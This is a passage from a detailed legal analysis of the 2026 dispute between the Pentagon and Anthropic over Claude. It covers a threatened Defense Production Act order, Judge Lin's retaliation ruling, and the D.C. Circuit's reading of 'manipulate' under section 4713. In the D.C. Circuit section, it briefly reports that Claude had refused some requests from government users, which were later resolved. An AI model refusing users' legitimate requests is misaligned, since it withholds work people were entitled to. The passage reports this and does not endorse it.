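An order to retrain Claude would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an old model under a new contract does. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act as letting the government order products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker disagreed, arguing that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which describes retraining a model fairly well. But the definition establishes what kinds of work the Act covers, and a judge could accept that development is covered without accepting that a company must develop something it has refused to make.

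Retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If choosing how a model responds is expression, like an editor's choice of what to print, the government might be compelling Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Anthropic would have a stronger claim over Claude's written answers than over software that guides a weapon, which the government would say it was buying for its function rather than for any message.

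The Pentagon may not have needed retraining, since Claude Gov already refused less than the commercial models and the two restrictions were contract terms. An order to retrain the model could have removed refusals, but it could not have resolved Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons, which was that the model was not reliable enough for them.

Retraining Claude would have depended on people the Pentagon said it did not trust. The Act excludes contracts of employment from its priorities power, so engineers could have resigned. Those who stayed would have been altering a military model under protest. If officials feared that Anthropic might secretly change Claude's behaviour, forcing it to retrain Claude would have made little sense, because retraining would have given it an opportunity to do so.

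### Two earlier attempts at compulsion

Yahoo fought a compulsory order in secret in 2007 and 2008. Under the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary surveillance law, the government had directed the company to help intelligence agencies monitor the communications of people believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused because it believed the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in closed hearings, ordered it to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked for a delay. The court refused the delay, and the government sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo began to comply in May, before the appeal was decided.

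Yahoo lost its appeal, *In re Directives*, in August. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review allowed Yahoo to argue on behalf of its customers but held that this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance was reasonable and did not need a warrant. A censored version of the opinion appeared in 2009 without Yahoo's name. The public learned about the threatened fine only in 2014, when the government declassified papers from the case. The ruling set a precedent in the government's favour, and for years other companies could not know which company had resisted or what it had risked.

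Apple's dispute was public from the start. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered the company to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's protection against repeated guesses at the passcode. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that help them carry out their work. Apple objected that the Act did not authorise the order and that forcing it to write code violated the First Amendment.

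The California court never ruled on those objections. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. The government soon got in, and the judge withdrew the order at its request. In a separate case, a magistrate judge in New York had already refused to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's iPhone, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

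An order to supply the existing Claude is closer to the case Yahoo lost, because Yahoo had to give access to communications its service already carried, under a statute written for that purpose. Forced retraining is closer to the San Bernardino order, which would have made Apple build something that weakened its own product. Rozenshtein pointed out that the Defense Production Act would put the government in a stronger position than the FBI had against Apple, because Congress wrote the act to compel production. An order to drop contract terms falls between the two cases, and neither precedent settles it.

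The Yahoo case also shows that a court ruling can come too late to help a company that challenges a government demand. Yahoo handed over data while its appeal was pending, and no later ruling could have made that data private again. If the Pentagon had obtained Claude without the restrictions for even a few weeks, a court could have restored the contract terms but could not have undone a surveillance operation carried out in the meantime.

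### What the threat achieved

A threat can work without a clear legal basis if the other side thinks challenging it is too risky. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. An order would have exposed the company to criminal penalties and an urgent lawsuit with an uncertain outcome, and Amodei had three days to decide whether to risk one.

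He refused after two. The threat failed in its immediate aim, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the supply chain designation, which Hegseth threatened at the same meeting. The pressure may have moved Anthropic closer to the Pentagon's position in its later drafts. But Anthropic appears to have agreed to drop its other restrictions months earlier, since the emails that began in December concerned only the last two.

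The threat also cannot explain other developers' first agreements. By 25 February several leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. The threat may have influenced companies that were still negotiating. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do, and a threat of compulsion could have the same effect.

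The Pentagon had its own reasons not to carry out the threat. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts called this use of the Act unprecedented and open to legal challenge. The Act was also due for renewal that year, and the Pentagon relied on it for much more than AI. Its 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for programmes under the Act, mostly to expand production of munitions, minerals and other supplies. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

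The House Financial Services Committee later voted 41 to 0 for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would limit use of the Title I powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Members had introduced it the day after Hegseth met Amodei, but they may not have been responding to the threat, since the Act needed renewing anyway. Under the bill, the president could still gain access to the powers by declaring a national emergency himself.

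Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, as both Rozenshtein and Judge Lin observed, because one treated Claude as essential to national defence and the other treated its maker as a danger. The Pentagon could reply that the military may depend on a supplier it does not trust. That would be a reason to find a replacement quickly, perhaps while using an order to keep the old model available. It would not explain why the Pentagon would want to force a company it considered dangerous to supply unrestricted Claude for the long term.

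The administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, according to Lawfare, and it turned to the designation and the government-wide ban. An order under the Act would have kept the Pentagon dependent on Anthropic and might have put the two restrictions before a judge within days. The designation needed no cooperation from the company, which may be why officials preferred it.

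## The California ruling that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation

The Pentagon avoided a court test of the Defense Production Act by excluding Anthropic instead of compelling it, but Anthropic sued within ten days, filing in San Francisco on 9 March 2026. Judge Lin decided the case without a trial in a 59-page order on 27 August. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, which a court grants only if no important fact is in genuine dispute and the law favours the side that asked. This is a demanding standard for a finding about motive. To hold that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, Judge Lin had to conclude that no reasonable person could read the evidence otherwise.

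### The three challenged actions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with the company, and the designation under section 3252. Trump and Hegseth had issued the order and the ban in social media posts. The designation had no end date, and Anthropic had 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider.

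Anthropic argued that all three actions violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which generally requires notice and a chance to respond. It also challenged Hegseth's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was the easiest to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers asked Judge Lin to disregard the post announcing the ban, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to give. She refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not hiring contractors that ignored it. Law firms had already warned clients that they might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. If the argument had succeeded, an official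 could have used an unlawful order to scare away a supplier's customers, then avoided review by admitting that the order was unlawful.

### Speech in a contract negotiation

The government denied that the case involved speech. It argued that Anthropic had refused a contract term, which is business conduct, and that a company should not gain constitutional protection for a bargaining position by explaining it to the press. This argument has some merit, because suppliers often complain publicly about a customer's terms, and procurement would become very slow if each complaint could support a First Amendment claim.

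Judge Lin rejected the argument, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), a case about public employees' unions, the Court treated bargaining with the government over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. The Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by targeting an organisation's business relationships.

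Judge Lin described Anthropic's protected speech as including what the company told the Pentagon privately about the two restrictions. But a company can hardly refuse a term without telling the buyer, so if the refusal is protected, a buyer who rejects the deal because of it might seem to be retaliating. Judge Lin avoided that result by leaving the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and condemning only the measures that went further.

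### The evidence of chilled speech

Anthropic next had to show that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. The government did not dispute this. The test is objective, so it did not matter that Amodei had continued to give interviews.

The contractors' trade associations described their members' fear of similar treatment, as well as terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to redesign their products for the government. The 38 AI company employees argued that the people who understand the technology best are best placed to see how someone could misuse it.

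Both groups supported Anthropic, and they mostly predicted silence rather than documenting it. The order does not identify an engineer who withdrew a warning or a company that dropped a criticism. Such evidence would be hard to find, because people who decide to keep quiet are unlikely to tell a court. Many others did speak up. According to AP (2026), Microsoft, retired military leaders and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic. Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) brought together civil liberties groups, the Cato Institute and a technology industry association. Most of these supporters had less to lose than a small contractor that depends on the Pentagon for its income.

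### The evidence of motive

The central question was why the government acted. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Both men announced the punishment publicly before officials had begun the formal risk assessment. Judge Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of a critic.

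Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, came after both posts, so it cannot have informed them. Judge Lin treated Michael's complaints about Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as direct evidence that speech had influenced the decision. Retaliation cases usually depend on inferences from timing and behaviour, because officials rarely list a company's press statements among their formal reasons for acting against it.

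Her reading of the posts is more open to dispute. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But Trump complained that Anthropic wanted to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, and Hegseth wrote that it was trying to seize a veto over military operations. Both complaints could be about the contract alone.

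### The government's failed rebuttal

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures against a company that refused its terms without speaking publicly. It argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

The ultimatum of 24 February supports this account, because Hegseth demanded a contract term and did not tell Amodei to stop giving interviews. He also made the threat two days before Amodei published his refusal.

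Judge Lin rebutted the government's case largely with its own words and conduct. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years while praising Claude and clearing Anthropic for secret work. The first mention of a supply chain risk in the record came after the negotiations had become public. The government cited an earlier email from Michael about "trust", but in it he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. The government's lawyers also said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

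The government then argued that a vindictive department would not have kept negotiating, but Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion. Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security less than two weeks before he signed the designation. To Judge Lin, the government appeared willing to buy Claude once it had punished Anthropic publicly.

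This evidence seriously weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. It is less clear evidence of whether they were punishing Anthropic for speaking or for saying no. An angry official might have treated a company that refused silently just as harshly. That could still be unlawful if officials lacked the authority or gave the company no hearing, but the First Amendment claim would be much weaker. The government had the burden of proof and produced no document from the time showing that it would have treated a silent company the same way. But an appeals court could accept all of Judge Lin's facts and still decide that the question of motive needed a trial.

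The government also cited a message Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February, in which he called the protections in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information, a technology news site, published the message on 4 March. Nothing in the record suggests that officials knew about it when Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, so it cannot explain his decision.

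### The test for contractors' speech

When the government disciplines its own employees for speech, courts use a more flexible test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). They weigh the employee's interest in speaking on a public matter against the employer's interest in running an effective service. The Supreme Court extended the test to independent contractors in 1996. If a city cancels a cleaning company's contract because its owner insulted the mayor, a court would weigh the owner's right to speak against the city's need for a workable relationship with the company.

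Judge Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond managing its own contracts. It had tried to control whom private companies did business with, and it had made a public example of Anthropic to influence others. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that actions beyond maintaining or ending a contract fall outside the test.

Judge Lin applied *Pickering* anyway, which makes the ruling harder to overturn if an appeals court prefers that test. The government's interest was national security, the strongest it could have claimed. But Trump's order covered agencies with no security role, and Hegseth's ban covered private business unrelated to the military. The government offered no evidence that protecting defence systems required either. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop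 criticism of the president, he would not say that this would violate the First Amendment.

The precedent most helpful to the government came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews Judge Lin's decisions. In 2026 it rejected unions' retaliation claim against an executive order. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and it had a legitimate basis in national security. Judge Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the measures themselves. An administration that learned from both cases could word an order neutrally and gather some security evidence, which would make retaliation much harder to prove even if the motive were the same.

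### The missing notice and hearing

To win on due process, Anthropic had to show that the government had taken something the Fifth Amendment protects. Damage to reputation is not enough by itself, so courts also look for the loss of a legal right. In 1971, the Supreme Court found both in a case about a law that let officials publicly name excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. Nine days before Judge Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit found both in the case of Hesai, a Chinese laser sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

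The measures took away Anthropic's right to be considered for government work on the same basis as anyone else, though it had no right to win a contract. The government replied that the company could not have suffered much stigma, because its revenue grew between April and June. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her March injunction had blocked the measures throughout that period.

The government also argued that Anthropic could have sought reconsideration or gone to court afterwards. A later hearing may be enough in an emergency, such as when officials need to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before it disappears. Nobody showed such urgency here. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so giving a week's notice would have done it little harm. It also had no need to keep its reasons secret, since its lawyers later filed the entire record publicly.

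Notice would also have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about the technology. In his memorandum he warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March. A week later he submitted another statement that discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

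### Who counts as an adversary

In 2010, when it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack, Congress passed the provision that became section 3252. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions described the source of that risk as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

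Michael reasoned that Anthropic met the definition because its restrictions amounted to a veto over operations. Judge Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. A usage restriction is an open demand that the buyer can read and reject before signing. She did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary. Officials would have had a much stronger case if they had found messages in which Anthropic employees planned to corrupt a model.

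The government's second argument was that Anthropic's hostility made future sabotage more likely, and that courts should accept such predictions from experts. Officials have to act on incomplete evidence, because sabotage could kill people before anyone can prove what happened. Judge Lin accepted that she owed deference but still required a reason to suspect this particular company. The government offered only its distrust of Anthropic. If distrust were enough, the word "adversary" would not limit the secretary's power, and he could designate any supplier he found difficult.

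Judge Lin was less convincing on whether milder measures would have worked. The government argued that Claude could still reach the Pentagon through other contractors. She replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum, and she cited a procurement rule that restricts subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude, and officials would first have had to suspend or debar Anthropic through a separate process. Milder measures may therefore have left a way for Claude to reach the Pentagon, though the Pentagon had not explained this when it acted.

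### Conceded errors and an arbitrary decision

Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that included no such discussion. Michael's risk assessment had also been used in place of the intelligence under secretary's. The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless because Hegseth was plainly committed to his decision.

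Judge Lin did not accept Hegseth's determination as an excuse for skipping the steps meant to test it. Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed, and members of Congress might have objected if his letters to them had contained more information.

She also found the decision arbitrary, meaning it lacked a genuine and reasoned explanation. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to favour an outcome before completing their analysis. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied, whereas Michael finished his memorandum in one business day. The only earlier document in support of the designation was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

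Judges normally review such decisions using only the agency's file, and in this case the file did not include Michael's email of 4 March about being "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin admitted the email under an exception for evidence of bad faith, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. That statement helps protect the ruling on appeal, because the government would gain little by getting the email excluded.

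### The claim that Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that no statute or constitutional power allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. It relied on the principle behind the 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Judge Lin rejected the claim. Under Supreme Court precedent, alleging that a president exceeded his statutory powers does not by itself raise a constitutional question, and Anthropic had only mentioned the relevant procurement laws in passing.

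Judge Lin blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and they had acted without due process. She did not rule that a president can never tell agencies to stop using a supplier, so a later order with a documented security reason and fair notice might survive.

Anthropic also lost part of a statutory claim, which failed against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because they had taken only interim steps. Several other agencies had described their decisions to drop Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin did not accept this, because the agencies had announced at the time that they were following the president's order.

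### From the March injunction to the final judgment

Judge Lin first blocked the three actions on 26 March, while the case was pending. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February and set a bond of only $100. It expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers. In the accompanying opinion, Lin wrote that if the military was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Fortune (2026) reported. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed that it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

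The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Later that month, at both sides' request, the appeals court paused the case until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the other designation. Not seeking a suspension hurt the government in August, when it asked for a seven-day delay of the final judgment. Judge Lin refused because the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

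The final relief went further than the March injunction. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes a separate order that cancelled the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the instructions that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive. Judge Lin also made the injunction permanent and kept authority to enforce it. Cancelling Hegseth's actions alone would not have stopped agencies from reviving Trump's directive.

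The government had asked Judge Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes. The D.C. Circuit had done this in Hesai's case, which involved only procedural errors. Judge Lin declined because Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition, and correcting the procedure would not change that. National Law Review reads each of her constitutional and statutory grounds as enough to support the relief. That may overstate the due process ground, since the Hesai ruling suggests that the lack of a hearing alone might have led only to a hearing.

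### What the victory protects

Paragraph 14 of the relief order preserves the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's products or move to another supplier by lawful means. The order restored Anthropic's chance to compete and other companies' freedom to deal with it, but not Anthropic's place on the Pentagon's systems. If a procurement officer later chooses a rival's model and cites its speed as the reason, Anthropic may suspect continued punishment but will struggle to prove it.

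The Pentagon did not defy the judgment by continuing to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, because that exclusion rested on the second designation, under section 4713. Congress sent challenges under that statute to the D.C. Circuit, so Judge Lin had no power to cancel the designation. The Pentagon would have defied her if it had kept enforcing the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider ban. The appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April, but the judges thought Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", according to CNA's *US court expedites Anthropic's legal battle with Department of Defense*.

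Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell exaggerated when he said the D.C. Circuit's 25 September ruling for the government "completely validates" the department's position. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, and that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

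The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal the California judgment. The day after the judgment, The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government said it would appeal, while Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) said only that it was expected to. The government would probably need to file a new appeal, because the permanent injunction has replaced the temporary one it challenged in April. The injunction stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it.

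A dispute over press access later in the year had a similar result. On 18 September Trump banned reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, and the outlets sued three days later. In October Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, protected the press passes of 78 journalists while the case continued. He found that Trump had probably acted out of anger at their coverage, and that the White House had given them no notice or chance to respond.

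The government appealed the next day, according to TheWrap's *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling*. The journalists kept their passes, but Kelly's order did not guarantee them places in the small press pools that travel with the president or cover events where space is limited. CNN faced restrictions on its pool assignments. Officials kept Politico off an Air Force One trip even after the court had first restored its credentials.

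## The D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic challenged its designation under section 4713 on 9 March 2026, the same day it sued in California. Because such challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, no trial judge examined the evidence first. On 25 September the court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented.

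The majority held that a company "manipulates" its own AI model under section 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the holding could apply to all of them.

### The April refusal to suspend the exclusion

Anthropic first asked the court to suspend the exclusion while it decided the case. Judges normally consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and whether a suspension would injure the other side or the public. The three judges left the first question open and decided the request on the harms alone. In an unsigned statement of 8 April, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and said they had found no precedent that shed much light on them.

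The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won, but they considered the harm mainly financial. In their view, a hearing before the exclusion would have helped Anthropic only by letting it try to keep its contracts, and the company had not shown that the measures had silenced it during the lawsuit. Amodei had also weakened the request by telling the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and telling his staff that people saw the company as heroes.

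On the government's side, the judges' first concern was that the military should not have to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during the war with Iran. They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for updates to Claude, that the two had recently disagreed about a military use, and that Amodei had publicly called some of the department's statements "completely false". They also wrote that they did not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment on national security.

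The judges may have overstated how much a suspension would have harmed the military. The Pentagon was already planning to use Claude for up to six more months, and it could still have ended its own agreement with Anthropic under ordinary contract rules. But a suspension would have made it harder to remove Claude from other contractors' products, and the Pentagon would have had to argue about this in court during a war.

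The court did expedite the case, setting oral argument for 19 May. The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Pentagon, and the answer became central to the ruling.

### Training as manipulation

Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design, operation or another stage of its life. The interference must also "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use, or the information on it. The majority did not find that Anthropic planned any sabotage, so the case depended on the word "manipulate".

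The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument, though people often use the word for something dishonest, such as manipulating a voter. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's later petition, the judges took the phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

On that reading, Anthropic arranges Claude's design and controls its operation by training it, and the company admits that it trains Claude not to perform some tasks. When Claude declines a request, the user cannot use it for that task, which is one of the effects the statute lists. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty", not just a risk. He added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant.

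Anthropic had supplied much of the evidence. In the opinion (on file at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), Katsas described how the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles about helpfulness, harm, privacy and political freedom. He quoted Amodei as saying that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic describes its training this way to show that it takes care over its models, but the description also makes it hard to deny that the company decides much of what Claude will and won't do.

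This evidence does not directly address the dispute, because the two restrictions were contract terms, not refusals trained into Claude Gov. The majority therefore relied on a prediction. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract, ETV Bharat reports.

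Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals of requests from government users, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

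The majority's third piece of evidence was the disagreement over a military operation abroad. RedState notes that press reports Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Katsas, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Judge Lin had not drawn that conclusion from the same episode.

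This reasoning better explains why the Pentagon might worry about any AI supplier than why Anthropic was different. OpenAI and Google also train their models and release new versions, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect. Anthropic differed because it had refused a contract term and quarrelled with the Pentagon. Under the majority's definition, many suppliers could qualify as supply chain risks, and the secretary decides which to exclude.

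### Henderson's reading of the same words

Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. According to National Law Review, she relied on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. For instance, a law about "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably does not cover aeroplanes. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts.

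A company that openly enforces limits its customer agreed to does nothing of that sort. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

The text of the 2018 statute gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, and a person can extract data without a bad motive. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older section 3252 has "an adversary". If lawmakers had wanted to cover only adversaries, they could have copied the earlier wording.

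But "any person" describes who may create the risk, not what that person must do. An American engineer with no foreign ties could hide malicious code in a product, and Congress had good reason to cover him, so the phrase is compatible with Henderson's reading. The majority's definition also makes most of the list redundant, because someone who sabotages a product or adds a malicious function is already controlling its design or operation. An honest manufacturer who decides what the product should do is controlling it too. Henderson's reading seems better because it makes less of the list redundant.

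Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

### Urgency and milder measures

Section 4713 normally requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding to exclude it. The head of the agency may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then provide them as soon as practicable. Hegseth declared that there was such an interest when he signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice the next day. According to its brief, it received the determination itself on 19 March.

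Hegseth had some grounds for haste. The country had been at war for three days, and the military's classified systems depended on a single model whose maker he distrusted. But the removal order allowed up to 180 days, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that it told officials to act "as soon as practical". A long removal can still need to start quickly, but Judge Lin had found no urgency that justified withholding notice.

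The majority accepted the need for speed and, by Anthropic's account, considered any missing procedure harmless. Courts sometimes excuse procedural mistakes that could not have affected the result. But when the mistake is a failure to hear the other side, this approach helps the official who is least willing to listen, because a hearing is least likely to change that official's decision. Judge Lin had rejected the same argument under section 3252.

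Both statutes also require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. He contrasted this with a designation usually reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

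The majority doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, noting that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It added that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. Neither point is very strong, because investors may value Anthropic for its private customers, and an agency can let a contract lapse without publicly saying that the supplier endangers national security.

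The majority's better argument was that reviewing each use of Claude would cause delay. Claude had spread through many systems, and officials might have spent months deciding whether it could stay in a translation tool but not in a targeting system. Hegseth preferred what the judges called a "clean break." A supplier that wants to keep the harmless uses will find this unfair, but a court is badly placed to run such a review for the military.

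### Free speech and due process

The majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He noted that the department had not punished Anthropic during years of such advocacy, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits.

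Judge Lin had also counted Anthropic's private arguments about the two restrictions as protected speech. The majority treated Anthropic's refusal as a business decision, which made the contract dispute an innocent explanation for the exclusion. How a judge separates protected speech from business decisions largely decides the question of motive, because the refusal and the criticism happened in the same weeks and concerned the same subject.

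The two courts also drew different conclusions from the continued negotiations. The majority concluded that officials were not hostile to Anthropic's opinions, while Judge Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both may be right, because people rarely keep bargaining with a company they believe will sabotage them or one they want only to punish.

The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, which are hard to justify by a dispute over one Pentagon contract. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a buyer that cannot get the terms it wants has an obvious reason to stop buying. But Judge Lin also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth had signed that designation on the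 same day as the exclusion, for largely the same reasons.

On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, and on 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, it informed the court that it had received the government's decision. The court later combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first and denied both in September.

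In August the same court had been more sympathetic to a due process claim by Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker. The day after that ruling, Anthropic sent the panel a letter about a new decision, presumably the Hesai ruling. The Hesai case suggests that D.C. Circuit judges do not always defer to the Pentagon on procedure.

### The two statutes compared

The California and D.C. Circuit cases involved the same model, the same negotiations and mostly the same memorandum by Emil Michael. The table compares how the two courts applied the definitions to those facts.

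| Element | Section 3252, as Judge Lin applied it | Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit majority applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary"; she found no sound basis for treating Anthropic as one | "Any person", which includes an American supplier |
| What act | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function or other subversion; an open usage restriction does not qualify | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function, data extraction or other manipulation; training a model to refuse tasks qualifies |
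| What intent | Hostile or covert purpose | No bad motive needed |
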